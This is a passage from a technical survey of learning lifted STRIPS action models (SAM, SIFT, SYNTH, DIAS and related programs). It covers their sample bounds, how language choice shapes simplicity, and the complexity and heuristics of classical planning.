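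For Delivery, the sum is 17, with seven for move and five each for pick and drop, so the bound is 807 trajectories. An irrelevant predicate raises the bound as much as a useful one. Adding uphill(x, y), for example, would raise the sum by 6 and the bound by 264, even if slopes never affected anything.

### What a ground learner has to relearn

Stern and Juba (2017), in *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, had earlier used the same pessimistic strategy without variables, treating each ground action as a separate thing to learn. Their sufficient number of trajectories is

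m ≥ (2 ln d · |A| / ε) · (|X| + log₂(2|A|/δ))

where |A| is the number of ground actions, |X| is the number of state variables and d is the largest number of values that a variable can take. In Delivery, the variables are the agent's cell, the place of each package and whether the hand is empty. With ε = δ = 5%, the two formulas give:

| Instance of Delivery | Ground actions | Lifted bound | Ground bound |
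|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 3 grid, 2 packages | 16 | 807 | about 11,800 |
| 5 × 5 grid, 5 packages | 330 | 807 | about 890,000 |
| 10 × 10 grid, 10 packages | 2,360 | 807 | about 12.4 million |

These are numbers that suffice in the worst case, and the ground formula is the looser of the two, so the ratios overstate the real difference. Juba and colleagues show where the difference comes from with three short trajectories in the truck world:

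- The truck and the package start at A. The truck drives to B and then to C.
- Both start at A. The truck loads the package and drives to B.
- The truck starts at A and the package at B. The truck drives to B, loads the package, drives to C and unloads it.

From these, SAM learns all three schemas correctly. The world has ten ground actions (four moves, three loads and three unloads), and only five of them occur. A ground learner learns nothing about the other five, so no plan made with its model can drive the truck back from C to B.

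The ground learner also keeps unnecessary preconditions for drives it has seen. The drive from A to B occurs three times, with the package at A, on the truck and at B. Since the package was never at C during that drive, the ground learner keeps "the package is not at C" as a precondition and won't drive the truck from A to B when the package is at C. SAM rules out such a condition because move has no parameter for a package. Restricting what a schema may mention therefore reduces the number of examples needed, in addition to the reduction from pooling evidence across objects. The restriction would be a handicap if a package's location did affect driving.

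More trajectories would not help with new objects either, since a ground model has no actions for them.

### Twelve domains and one trajectory each

Juba and colleagues tested SAM on twelve domains from the International Planning Competition. For each domain, they generated problems, solved them with an ordinary planner that had the true model, and gave SAM the resulting trajectories one step at a time until the learned model was equivalent to the true one. One trajectory was enough in eleven domains, and Parking took two. In Transport, where the instances had up to 3,600 ground actions, SAM needed at most 24 steps. A ground learner would need at least one example of each of those actions.

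FAMA, an earlier program that treats the search for a model as a planning problem, also recovered every domain, but it took up to four trajectories and usually more steps than SAM. On the largest version of Floortile, a domain about robots painting floors, FAMA needed 52 steps and SAM needed 16. The number of steps did depend on the number of objects. In the blocks domain, SAM needed 13 steps with 7 blocks and 42 with 14, probably because some kinds of action first occur later in a longer plan.

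The gap between one trajectory and several hundred has a few causes. Theorem 5 counts a whole trajectory as one example, though a trajectory may contain dozens of actions, each of which can delete several literals at once. A literal that is false half the time an action occurs has less than one chance in a thousand of remaining after ten independent uses of that action. The theorem also has to hold for every distribution of problems. If only one problem in twenty requires unloading, there is about a 60% chance that ten trajectories will contain no unloading. The competition's generators make learning much easier because nearly every problem uses nearly every action.

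*A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning*, by Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues, proves that for some distributions every learning algorithm needs on the order of (V + ln(1/δ))/ε examples to reach error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Here V is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, a measure of how many different patterns of answers the hypotheses can produce. For conjunctions over n facts, V is about n.

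The experimenters also knew when to stop, because they had the true model to compare with. A user without it could not tell that the schemas were already right after one trajectory, but could freeze the learned model and test it on new trajectories. Only one hypothesis is then being tested, so |H| is 1 and the counting bound falls to 60. If the model allows every action in 60 new trajectories, the user can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than one problem in twenty.

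### When the assumptions fail

Theorem 5 assumes that new problems come from the same distribution as the training problems. Safety does not depend on this assumption, so a SAM model used on unfamiliar instances still never produces a plan that fails, but it may find fewer plans. In *Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models* (Mordoch, Shperberg and colleagues, 2023), a model learned from 80 trajectories in a planetary rover domain still didn't allow a rover to transmit rock data unless it also had equipment for analysing soil. So although the bound does not depend on the number of objects, training on small problems isn't guaranteed to be enough for large ones.

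SAM also assumes that different parameters always stand for different objects. Suppose the only record of an action link(x, y) is link(o, o), after which o is locked. The action may lock x, y or both. Juba and colleagues' extended algorithm splits such an ambiguous action into several versions, each usable only where its effects are certain, but the number of versions can grow exponentially.

Preconditions and effects must be plain conjunctions, because if an effect may depend on a further condition, the learner has to consider every condition that could trigger it. *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects* (2024) proves that the number of trajectories needed can then grow exponentially with the size of the conditions, so that size must be limited. An agent that chooses its own experiments can learn from fewer samples. In *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified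 Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration* (2026), the program OHCAM tries actions whose results are still uncertain, and it needed fewer samples than earlier methods on benchmark domains and a robot arm.

#### Numbers

With numeric quantities, the set of hypotheses becomes infinite and the counting argument no longer applies. Mordoch and colleagues assume instead that numeric preconditions are linear inequalities. The allowed states then form a convex region, so any state between allowed states is also allowed. If a robot has driven with 20 units of charge and with 60, it can drive with 40. Their first algorithm, N-SAM, needs at least n + 1 suitably independent observations of an action that involves n quantities. The improved version, N-SAM\*, can use an action after one observation, and they prove that no safe learner can allow actions in more states from the same data.

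No safe learner can learn even a simple condition like an unknown inequality between two quantities, such as x ≤ y, from successful examples alone. Suppose the observed states lie along an arc. A straight line can separate any unseen point on the arc from all the points the learner has seen, so the learner can never be sure that the unseen point is allowed.

In practice, a cautious learner can rule out many valid actions. In a domain called Counters, after 80 trajectories, N-SAM\* allowed 64% of the action uses that were possible and none that were impossible. PlanMiner, a learner with no safety guarantee, allowed all the possible ones, but 17% of the uses it allowed would have failed.

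#### Hidden facts

Le, Juba and Stern (2024), in *Learning Safe Action Models with Partial Observability*, study trajectories with some atoms hidden. If an atom is always hidden, a safe learner can't allow any action, since that atom might be a precondition. They therefore assume that when a non-precondition literal is false, the learner observes its atom both before and after the action with probability at least η. The number of trajectories sufficient for learning then grows by a factor of 1/η.

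In their experiments on Ferry, a domain about carrying cars between locations, the learner needed 4 transitions to learn the preconditions when every atom was visible, 42 when each atom was visible with probability 0.3, and 355 when that probability was 0.1. These increases are close to what we would expect, because an atom that is visible with probability 0.1 in each state is visible both before and after an action only 1% of the time.

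Records can also leave out an action's arguments. A Delivery trace might record that the agent picked up p1 but not where. *Learning Lifted Action Models From Traces of Incomplete Actions and States* (2025) recovers missing arguments by searching for a description, built from the known predicates, that always fits exactly one object. In this example, the description could be "the cell where the agent is". *Neurosymbolic Action Model Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) uses images instead of atoms, and finds that its neural method still recovers schemas well when masks cover random patches of the image or the region that the action affects.

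#### Chance and noise

If actions have random results, the learner also has to estimate probabilities. Deng and Juba (2026), in *Stochastic Safe Action Model Learning*, give an algorithm for actions with a small number of possible outcomes, each of which may change any number of facts. For example, a gripper's lift action has two outcomes if it usually lifts the package and sometimes leaves it where it was. Earlier work assumed that chance affects each fact independently. This does not fit the gripper, because whether it holds the package and whether the package has left its cell depend on the same random outcome. For a fixed limit on the number of outcomes, the number of trajectories needed grows only polynomially.

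Errors in the record are more troublesome, because SAM permanently deletes a precondition after one contrary observation, so a single misread sensor can make the model unsafe. Juba and colleagues expect the method to cope if every fact is misread at the same rate, or if the rates are known, though safety would then hold only with high probability. If the rates are unknown and differ between facts, and actions also have random results, they think a safe model is impossible to learn. A fact recorded as true in 99 of 100 uses of an action might be a real precondition that was misread once, or it might just usually be true.

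## How predicates and actions are recovered from raw transitions

SAM and related algorithms learn schemas from states already described with predicates. Learning from a bare record of which states lead to which others is harder, because the learner must also find the predicates.

### The inverse problem

A domain and an instance together determine a state graph. Bonet and Geffner (2019), in *Learning First-Order Symbolic Representations for Planning*, posed the inverse problem of finding the simplest domain, with one instance per graph, that generates one or more given state graphs. The input graphs don't show which facts hold in each state, and their edges are labelled with at most a type of action, such as "pick", without the objects involved. The generated graphs must have exactly the same structure as the input graphs, so missing edges also constrain the solution.

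Their program searches on two levels. The outer level tries out sizes: how many predicates there are, how many arguments each predicate and schema has, and how many objects the instance contains. For each choice of sizes, the program writes one long logical formula and passes it to a SAT solver, which looks for an assignment of true and false that satisfies it. The unknowns are the preconditions and effects of each schema and the atoms that are true at each node. The formula requires that:

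- every edge is one schema applied to particular objects, with its preconditions true at the start node and its effects true at the end node;
- all other atoms keep their values along the edge;
- wherever the preconditions of an action hold, the graph has an edge for it;
- any two nodes differ in at least one atom.

Bonet and Geffner tried to recover a domain for the Towers of Hanoi from the graph for three discs and three pegs, which has 27 nodes and 78 edges. They tested a random tenth of the 6,390 possible choices of sizes, and only one gave a solution within the time limit. Its domain also fitted the graphs for four discs and for four pegs. In Gripper, a domain about a robot that carries balls between rooms, they found eight solutions, but two failed on instances with a different number of balls, so a domain that fits one graph can still be incorrect.

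### Two packages and three cells

In a Delivery world with three cells in a row and two packages, a learner can work out the domain's five predicates and three action schemas from a graph of 45 nodes and 96 edges, even though the nodes and edges don't name any cells or packages. These predicates and schemas generate the graph and are also valid for any grid and any number of packages.

The learner must include these distinctions to reproduce the graph. If the packages had no names, the state with p1 in c1 and p2 in c2 would be the same as the state with the two swapped, and the graph would have 27 nodes. Without an adjacency predicate, the agent could step from c1 straight to c3, and the graph would have 90 move edges instead of 60.

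A learner can recover the wrong domain if its training world is too small. *Learning First-Order Representations for Planning from Black-Box States* (Rodriguez, Bonet and colleagues, 2021) defines the simplest domain as the one with the fewest schema arguments in total. Ties are broken by the arguments of predicates that actions change, then by those of static predicates, which no action changes, and finally by the largest number of atoms true in any state. Delivery has six schema arguments. With one package on three cells, pick and drop do not have to name the package, so four arguments are enough to generate the same 12-node graph. The ranking therefore prefers a domain that cannot describe a second package. With two cells, leaving out adj saves two arguments and doesn't change the graph, but the resulting domain is wrong on a longer row.

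Rodriguez and colleagues observed the same failure in Blocksworld, a domain about stacking blocks on a table. Using answer set programming, they could prove in many cases that no simpler description existed. The provably simplest domain learned from the graph for three blocks failed on other numbers of blocks, but the one learned from four blocks passed every test. For Hanoi, they also gave the learner only the edges that a random walk had crossed. With 20% of the edges, none of ten learned domains generalised, and some had two schema arguments where the puzzle needs three. With 60%, all ten generalised. The graph itself does not show whether it contains enough transitions, so the researchers had to check the learned domains on other instances.

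### SIFT: predicates from sequences of actions

The SAT method needs complete graphs and does not scale beyond a few hundred states. Later programs work from traces, which are records of actions carried out in sequence. Some programs' traces record more than others, and the table shows what each program receives when the agent picks up p1 in c2.

| Program | Record of the action | Record of the states | What the program must find |
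|---|---|---|---|
| SIFT | pick(p1, c2) | none | predicates, preconditions, effects |
| SYNTH | pick(p1) | the true atoms | the cell, preconditions, effects |
| SIFT+ | pick(p1) | none | the cell, predicates, preconditions, effects |
| DIAS | pick | the true atoms | both objects, preconditions, effects |

SIFT, introduced in *Learning Lifted STRIPS Models from Action Traces Alone* (Gösgens, Jansen and Geffner, 2024), defines a predicate only by the set of actions that change it. For instance, hold(o) changes whenever o is the first argument of a pick or a drop, so its set is {pick[1], drop[1]}. The set for the relation at(o, x) is {pick[1,2], drop[1,2]}. Because the actions in the trace have finitely many arguments, there are finitely many such sets, and SIFT can test them one by one.

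The test relies on an assumption that every effect really changes something, so that no action adds an atom that is already true or deletes one that is already false. Consecutive actions that affect the same atom must then alternate between making it true and making it false. Take this trace:

```
pick(p1, c2), move(c2, c1), drop(p1, c1), pick(p1, c1)
```

Under the candidate {pick[1], drop[1]}, the actions that affect the atom for p1 are pick, drop and pick. If pick makes the atom true and drop makes it false, the signs alternate, so the candidate survives. Under the candidate {pick[1]}, only the two picks affect the atom, so pick would have to make it true once and false once, and SIFT rejects the candidate. The trace does not determine whether pick makes the surviving atom true or false, but this doesn't matter, because "held" and "not held" carry the same information.

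SIFT limits the number of candidates by inferring types. Two argument positions have the same type if the same object appears in both. In Gripper this reduces the candidates with two arguments from 16,383 to 12. In the researchers' version of Delivery, 62 candidates remained and five passed, although the original domain had only three changing predicates. The extra ones are true but redundant. In Blocksworld, for example, SIFT finds a relation that holds when two blocks touch, whichever is on top. SIFT keeps the redundant predicates too, then takes as an action's preconditions whatever held every time the action was recorded.

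SIFT treats static predicates crudely, by listing in each instance the combinations of objects allowed for each action. On the 10 × 10 grid with ten packages, this would take 2,360 atoms, one per ground action, instead of the 360 adjacency atoms. Gösgens and colleagues argue that a shorter list would be more convenient but has "nothing to do with generalization", since somebody has to supply the static facts of a new instance either way.

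SIFT was tested on 14 domains by checking, on larger instances, whether the learned domain accepted valid action sequences and rejected invalid ones. With full state graphs as input, the largest with almost 650,000 edges, all 14 domains passed every test. They also passed with partial graphs. With five plain traces per domain, 12 of the 14 passed completely, but Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, reached 4%, and Grid, a domain about keys and locked cells, reached 0%.

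In both failures, random actions soon lead into dead ends, such as a box stuck in a corner, and the rest of the trace contains little information. In Sokoban, an average of 126 candidate predicates remained, compared with three when the input was a graph. Adding an action that pulls boxes back removed the dead ends, and SIFT then learned the domain perfectly. Unlike a graph, a single Grid trace also can't show that unlocking a cell from different sides leads to the same state, because the agent unlocks each cell at most once.

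The scores of 100% are less informative about how much data a user would need, because the researchers set the trace lengths to roughly the minimum at which five traces gave perfect results. In Delivery, the pass rate was 36% with one trace of this length, 68% with two, and 100% with four.

### SYNTH: arguments that nobody recorded

SIFT needs the full list of action arguments, which already contains a lot of information about the domain. In the sliding-tile puzzle, the arguments for each move must include the tile, the cell it leaves and the cell it enters, but someone watching the puzzle would probably record only "up" or "left".

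*Learning Lifted Action Models From Traces of Incomplete Actions and States* introduced SYNTH, which starts from records that include only the arguments needed to choose an action. It learns models in STRIPS+, an extension of STRIPS in which a schema may contain variables beyond its arguments if the preconditions leave only one possible value for each. For instance, Pick(o) can have the precondition agent-at(z) because the agent is in only one cell at a time.

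To find these variables, SYNTH adds atoms to a description one at a time and checks each attempt against every recorded use of the action. If no object fits in some state, it discards the last atom. If several objects fit, it adds another. Once exactly one object fits every time, SYNTH treats that object as a new argument and uses it to look for others. For an action right(), it first finds the agent's cell and then uses that cell to find the one to its right. This leaves the task that SAM solves, with complete states and complete actions.

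The states may lack some predicates. For example, the sliding-tile puzzle normally has a predicate for the blank cell, but SYNTH doesn't need it, because the blank is the only cell with no tile on it.

From one random trace per domain, SYNTH learned all 14 test domains with a verification score of 100%, although the traces included on average only half of the action arguments. It also succeeded in four more tests with some predicates removed. Again, the researchers chose instances and traces large enough for the method to work. With separate row and column coordinates, the tile puzzle needed a board of at least 5 × 5, because smaller boards produced descriptions that picked out a single object only by accident. In Gripper, SYNTH identified the robot's destination as "the room where the robot is not", which works only because there are two rooms. This is the same kind of mistake as inferring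 from two cells that the agent can jump anywhere.

### Combining the two

SIFT invents the predicates that SYNTH needs to find action arguments, but SIFT itself needs all of those arguments. In *Learning Lifted Action Models from Traces with Minimal Information About Actions*, Gösgens, Jansen and Geffner (2026) combine the two in a loop called SYNTH+, or SIFT+ when the learner observes no predicates. The loop depends on a new kind of candidate predicate whose last argument has only one possible value at any time.

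Suppose the traces for Delivery contain only move(y), pick(o) and drop(), with y the destination and o the package. SIFT+ can recover the domain as follows:

1. It tests a predicate that every move(y) makes true for y and false for whichever cell it was true for before. This is agent-at.
2. It uses agent-at to add the current cell to each action, which gives move(x, y), pick(o, x) and drop(x).
3. It tests a predicate that pick makes true for o and that the next drop makes false. This is hold, and it tells the program which package each drop concerns.
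4. With all the arguments restored, it finds at(o, x) by the ordinary SIFT test.

The method works if the program can learn the predicates in some such order. If a predicate and an argument each depend on the other, the loop cannot begin. The proof also assumes that the agent can always return to the initial state, though the program learned some domains where this is false. SIFT+ reached 100% on all 14 test domains from traces that contained on average 55% of the arguments. SYNTH+ also reached 100% on three harder cases, such as a version of Delivery in which the agent's actions were up, down, left, right, pick(o) and drop(), and the learner could see the agent's cell and the layout of the grid. The search can be slow. For Driverlog, a domain about drivers and trucks, SIFT+ tested about 1.5 million candidates of the new kind and took 31 hours.

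### DIAS: the same schemas by gradient descent

*Differentiable Learning of Lifted Action Schemas for Classical Planning* (Reiter, Gebler and Geffner, 2026) uses a neural network called DIAS, which receives the atoms before and after each action and the action's name without its arguments.

For each transition, DIAS builds a graph whose nodes are the objects and whose edges are the atoms, with separate edge types for the atoms that the action added and deleted. A graph neural network turns each object into a vector by repeatedly updating the numbers attached to each node using those of its neighbours. Every action has five slots, and an attention mechanism uses the vectors to choose an object for each slot. For each atom that can be formed from an action's slots, DIAS also stores the probabilities that the action requires it as a precondition, adds it or deletes it. It applies these probabilities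 to the chosen objects to predict the next state, then adjusts its parameters to reduce the prediction error. A secondary training aim is to have few effects and many preconditions. After training, every atom whose probability is above one half goes into an ordinary schema.

The researchers trained DIAS on a random walk in one small instance and tested it on three larger ones. From action names alone, it learned nine of 14 domains perfectly in all ten runs, and Hanoi and Logistics in nine runs. It learned Sokoban in only two runs, again because of dead ends, and two versions of a satellite domain in none. Bonet and Geffner's 2026 slides contain results from another version of these experiments, in which 12 of 13 domains were learned correctly in most runs. Sokoban was learned in six of ten runs there, so results on the difficult domains vary a good deal with the setup.

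One satellite domain failed because many of its actions change nothing. In 78% of the recorded uses of "take image", the satellite already had the image. DIAS can explain such a transition by assuming that the action's preconditions were false, so these cases do not help it remove preconditions that are too strict. In the one failed run on Logistics, the learned schema for unloading a package required the city to have a second location that is not an airport, which was always true in the training instance.

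L1, a symbolic program that takes the same input, recovered six of 13 domains when its developers ran it on one of each domain's training walks. DIAS was more accurate, but its results are not guaranteed to be correct. When noise flipped one random atom per transition, DIAS still learned Delivery in all five runs but never learned Blocksworld, Driverlog or Logistics exactly.

### An agent that occupies two cells

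The slides also describe a very simple world on which both SYNTH and DIAS fail. The agent consists of two green cells, one above the other, and moves up, down, left and right. The learner observes which cells are green and which cells are above or to the right of which others.

A person can write a STRIPS+ action for moving right that finds two green cells, one above the other, makes the cells to their right green, and removes the green from the old ones. SYNTH can't learn this action because it identifies objects one at a time. "Green" fits two cells, and to pick out the upper one, SYNTH would need a condition on both cells together. DIAS can identify the cells that change, but according to Bonet and Geffner it can't express how to choose them as preconditions over the given predicates. A new predicate for "the topmost green cell" would let SYNTH learn the action, but SYNTH would have to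 invent it, and it would not work for agents of other shapes.

### Learning from images

In all of these experiments, the learner receives either symbols or the identity of each state, but a robot with a camera has neither. LatPlan, an early system for images, encodes each picture as a list of true-or-false values and learns actions on those values. Its model is propositional, so it does not carry over to a different set of objects.

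ROSAME, a system by Xi, Gould and Thiébaux, learns lifted schemas with two neural networks. One estimates from each image which atoms are true, and the other holds the preconditions and effects of each schema. Applying an action's schema to the estimate for one image should give the estimate for the next, and any mismatch trains both networks. The first version needed a record of every action. *Learning Lifted Action Models from Unsupervised Visual Traces* (2026), by the same three researchers, extended the method to sequences without observed actions. According to Reiter and colleagues, the new version still needs the first and last states of each sequence in symbolic form, and its models have limited accuracy. Bonet and Geffner, in their slides, call the results on images "mixed". Reiter and colleagues therefore chose to solve the symbolic problem almost perfectly first, and aim to attach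 DIAS later to a network that recognises objects and relations.

### Short in which language?

The inverse problem is to find the simplest description, which depends on the language and on how simplicity is measured. Early in their work, Bonet and Geffner looked for propositional descriptions with as few variables, or as few changes of variables, as possible. They got a Gray code, a binary numbering of the states in which neighbouring numbers differ in one digit. Six digits are enough to number the 45 states of the small Delivery world, whereas the propositional description with meaningful facts has twelve variables. But no digit stands for a fact such as "the agent is in c2", and the code is useless for a longer corridor. They obtained meaningful predicates only when they searched for first-order descriptions, which they attribute to the reuse of actions and relations.

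Even in first-order STRIPS, a short domain can be worthless. Suppose we introduce one object for each of the 45 nodes, a predicate here(n) for the current node, and three static predicates that list the move, pick and drop edges of the graph. The schemas all look like this:

```
move(n, m)
  Pre: here(n), move-edge(n, m)
  Eff: here(m), not here(n)
```

This domain reproduces the Delivery graph exactly. It also passes any test on new instances, because it can reproduce every graph with the same three action labels. Like Delivery, it has six schema arguments, but its only changing predicate has one argument, while Delivery's changing predicates have four in total. It is therefore simpler than Delivery under the ranking of Rodriguez and colleagues. The learning programs exclude it only by limiting the number of objects, to seven in the SAT version and ten in the later one. Its instance contains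 142 objects, static facts and initial atoms in total, compared with 13 for Delivery's, so a sensible measure of simplicity has to include the instance.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman described the general difficulty in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He defined "grue" to apply to things examined before some future time t if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the evidence equally well, but they make conflicting predictions about emeralds first examined after t. Simplicity favours "green" only after we have decided which words are basic, because someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need to mention t to define "green".

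An odd vocabulary can still generalise well. Rodriguez and colleagues' program described the Tower of Hanoi with a single changing predicate, p(x, y), which means "y is on x" when x and y are different and "x is clear" when they are the same. A person would be unlikely to choose this predicate, but the domain works for other numbers of discs and pegs.

A theorem about Kolmogorov complexity is sometimes taken to remove the dependence on language. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of some data x is the length of the shortest program that produces x. For any two general-purpose programming languages U and V, there is a constant c such that, for all x,

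K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

An interpreter for V can be written in U and put in front of any V program. The constant c is the length of that interpreter, so it is the same for all data and hardly matters when there is a very large amount of it. But the three Delivery schemas take up only about 240 characters, and an interpreter may well be longer, so changing the language can change which of two descriptions of this size is shorter.

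The theorem also doesn't apply to the choice between propositional and lifted STRIPS, because neither is a general-purpose programming language, and an interpreter for lifted schemas can't be written as a propositional planning description. The gap between them grows without limit as packages and cells are added, because only the propositional rules multiply.

The Occam bound requires the language to be fixed before anyone sees the data, but it holds for any language fixed this way, so it does not indicate which one contains a correct description. Goodman's answer to the problem of choosing a language was to trust predicates that have a record of successful predictions. STRIPS has a similar record. Its designers created it for a robot around 1970, and researchers have since used it for hundreds of unrelated problems. When many domains share a language, we count its description length only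 once, and nobody can have tailored it to a particular data set.

Reiter and colleagues replaced the STRIPS effects in DIAS with a more expressive alternative, a small neural network that could compute any effect from the atoms over the chosen objects. This version learned the domain exactly in 82 of 140 runs, compared with 110 for the original. It did better only on Sokoban, and it never learned Driverlog, Logistics or Spanner. Both DIAS and SIFT benefit from the narrow range of schemas that STRIPS allows. The benefit cannot come from finding the shortest schemas, because DIAS deliberately collects as many preconditions as it can and SIFT does not minimise the length of its domains.

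These comparisons favour STRIPS in one respect, because almost all of the graphs and traces came from domains that people had first written in STRIPS or PDDL. The results show that learners can often recover a compact STRIPS description where one exists, but not how often one exists for worlds that nobody has yet modelled. The agent with two cells suggests that even simple worlds may need predicates that the learner doesn't have.

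## How compact descriptions change the cost of planning

By the usual theoretical measure, finding a plan from a STRIPS description, handwritten or learned, gets harder as the description gets shorter. In practice, planners use the structure of short descriptions to solve problems whose state graphs are too large for any computer to store.

### Three measures of the same task

In a state graph, a plan is a path. Helmert (2009), in *Computational complexity of classical planning*, notes that finding one takes time polynomial in the size of the graph. When the input is a compact description instead of the graph itself, the complexity is different. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that deciding whether a propositional STRIPS problem has a plan is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with memory polynomial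 in the length of the input, with no limit on time. The complete problems are the hardest of these, and a polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would give a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem in PSPACE.

A program can decide whether a plan exists using polynomial memory, even though a plan over n facts may need almost 2^n steps. To test whether the goal is reachable in N steps, it can try every state as the halfway point and test each half in the same way, down to single steps. It only has to remember the tests in progress, which are nested about n levels deep. For ten packages on a 10 × 10 grid, with 1,111 facts, this would take less than a megabyte. But the program would take far too long to run, because it tries every possible halfway state at every level.

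The problem is also as hard as any in PSPACE, because a planning problem can encode any computation that fits in polynomial memory. *Computational Complexity of Planning* (Helmert and Röger, 2025) presents a version of this encoding in which the facts record the computer's internal state, its position in memory and the symbol in each memory cell. Each instruction becomes one action per cell, and a plan exists exactly when the computation accepts. Bylander showed that planning is still PSPACE-complete even if every action has only two preconditions and two effects. Deciding whether a plan exists takes polynomial time if all preconditions are positive and actions never make a fact false.

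Variables make planning harder still. Erol, Nau and Subrahmanian (1995), in *Complexity, decidability and undecidability results for domain-independent planning*, proved that planning with variables is EXPSPACE-complete, which means that the memory needed can grow exponentially with the length of the input. This is because each extra argument of a predicate takes a few characters to write but multiplies the number of its ground atoms by the number of objects. A predicate with 30 arguments fits on a few lines but has about a billion groundings with only two objects.

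Complexity classes measure work against the length of the input, so the same planning problem can be polynomial in the size of its state graph, PSPACE-hard when described propositionally and EXPSPACE-hard when described in a first-order language. A planner can always ground the first-order description and continue as before, so using the shorter description adds no work. The hardest first-order problems are too large for anyone to write out propositionally. Chen and colleagues therefore attribute the EXPSPACE result to the compactness of the language.

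Erol and colleagues also found that deciding whether a plan of at most k steps exists can be easier than deciding whether any plan exists. A limit k written in ordinary digits is at most exponential in the number of digits, so it rules out the plans of doubly exponential length that some first-order problems need.

The EXPSPACE result assumes that the action schemas are part of the input, with no limit on their number of arguments. But people usually write one domain and solve many instances of it. In Delivery, no predicate or schema has more than two arguments, so the ground description grows only polynomially with the number of objects. Erol and colleagues conclude that planning in any fixed STRIPS domain is in PSPACE, and that it is PSPACE-complete for some domains. The universal domain of Haslum and Corrêa is an extreme case, because it can express every propositional problem. Delivery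 is at the easy extreme, because whenever the agent can reach all the packages and their destinations, fetching the packages one by one gives a plan without any search.

### Ignoring what actions delete

A planner that has no such rule usually searches from the initial state and generates other states as it needs them. To decide which to explore next, it uses a heuristic, an estimate of how many steps remain. People have long written heuristics for individual puzzles by hand. *Planning as heuristic search* (Bonet and Geffner, 2001) shows how to compute one automatically from any STRIPS description.

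They begin with an easier problem, the delete relaxation, in which actions add atoms but never delete any. Whatever becomes true stays true. The shortest plan for this problem is never longer than the shortest real plan, but finding it is NP-hard. Bonet and Geffner therefore estimate the cost of each atom separately:

- An atom that is true in the current state costs 0.
- Any other atom costs 1 plus the total cost of the preconditions of the cheapest action that adds it.

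The additive heuristic is the sum of the costs of the goal atoms. Consider a corridor of three cells, A, B and C, with the agent at A and a package p at C that has to be brought to A:

| Atom | Cheapest action that adds it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| agent-at(A), at(p, C), freehand | none needed | 0 |
| agent-at(B) | move(A, B) | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| agent-at(C) | move(B, C) | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| hold(p) | pick(p, C) | 1 + (2 + 0 + 0) = 3 |
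| at(p, A) | drop(p, A) | 1 + (0 + 3) = 4 |

The estimate is 4, but the real plan has six steps: two moves to C, a pick, two moves back and a drop. The estimate is lower because moving to C doesn't delete agent-at(A) in the relaxed problem, so the agent can pick up the package at C and drop it at A without moving back.

Along the real plan, the estimates are 4, 4, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the true distances are 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. The estimate is exact once the agent reaches C, but it does not fall during the first two moves, even though they bring the agent closer to the goal. Bonet and Geffner's first planner, HSP, always moved to a neighbouring state with the lowest estimate, so it had to count steps without improvement and restart when there were too many.

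The additive heuristic can also be too high, because it counts shared steps twice. If the goal is to hold the package and be at C, it gives 3 + 2 = 5, although three steps achieve both. Taking the largest estimate instead of the sum never overestimates, but it ignores the other goals. The widely used FF heuristic, from the planner of the same name, extracts a plan for the relaxed problem and counts its distinct actions. With two packages at C, both due at A, it gives 6, because it counts the walk to C once, whereas the additive heuristic gives 8. The shortest real plan takes 12 steps, because the agent can carry only one package at a time.

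Computing these costs takes time polynomial in the number of ground atoms and actions. The 10 × 10 grid with ten packages has about 3,500 atoms and actions, compared with 1.1 × 10²² states. The computation is fast because states share atoms. For example, the cost of agent-at(C) is the same wherever the other packages are.

Geffner points out that a flat graph yields no such estimate, and the formulas also show why. The nodes have no structure in common, so a STRIPS description needs a separate atom for each one, such as here(n). The procedure still works on that description and even gives exact distances, but only by searching the whole graph, which is the work the heuristic was supposed to reduce.

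At the 1998 planning competition, HSP solved 82 of the 140 problems in the first round, and the other three planners solved 63 or 64 each. HSP often took longer than they did or found longer plans. In the smaller second round, it solved 9 of 15 problems, and the best of the others solved 11.

### Problems of small width

Heuristics reduce search effort but don't explain why so many benchmark problems are easy. In *Width and Serialization of Classical Planning Problems* (2012), Lipovetzky and Geffner proposed an explanation that doesn't involve distance estimates.

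Their search procedure, IW(k), is a breadth-first search that discards every new state unless it makes some combination of at most k atoms true for the first time in the search. With n atoms, there are on the order of n^k such combinations, so IW(k) keeps at most that many states. For a fixed k, this is polynomial in n. The full algorithm, IW, runs IW(0), IW(1), IW(2) and so on until it finds a plan.

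In the corridor, IW(1) keeps the states in which the agent first reaches B, first reaches C, or first holds the package. When the agent carries the package back to B, no single atom is new, because the agent has already been at B and held the package. IW(1) discards this state and fails. IW(2) keeps it, because hold(p) and agent-at(B) have never been true together, and finds the six-step plan.

The width of a problem is the smallest k for which there is a chain of combinations of at most k atoms, with the following properties. The first combination is true at the start, and the shortest plans for the last one are also shortest plans for the goal. Any shortest plan for one combination becomes a shortest plan for the next when one action is added. For the corridor, the chain is:

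agent-at(A) → agent-at(B) → agent-at(C) → hold(p) → hold(p) and agent-at(B) → hold(p) and agent-at(A) → at(p, A)

Since the largest combination has two atoms and IW(1) fails, the width is 2. It is still 2 for delivering one package on any larger grid with any number of other packages. On the 10 × 10 grid with ten packages, IW(2) keeps at most about 618,000 of the 1.1 × 10²² states. Lipovetzky and Geffner prove that IW(k) finds a shortest plan whenever the width is k. They also prove that the standard domains Blocksworld, Logistics and the sliding-tile puzzle have width at most 2 for single-atom goals.

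To check other domains, they split competition problems into 37,921 problems with one goal atom each, and recorded the smallest k at which IW(k) found a plan. Averaged over the domains, k was 1 for 37% of problems, 2 for 51% and higher for 12%. Barman, a domain about mixing drinks, was one of the exceptions, as 91% of its problems needed a k above 2. IW solved 34,627 of the problems, plain breadth-first search solved 8,762, and a greedy search guided by the additive heuristic solved 34,849. IW did almost as well as the greedy search although it uses the goal only to recognise when to stop.

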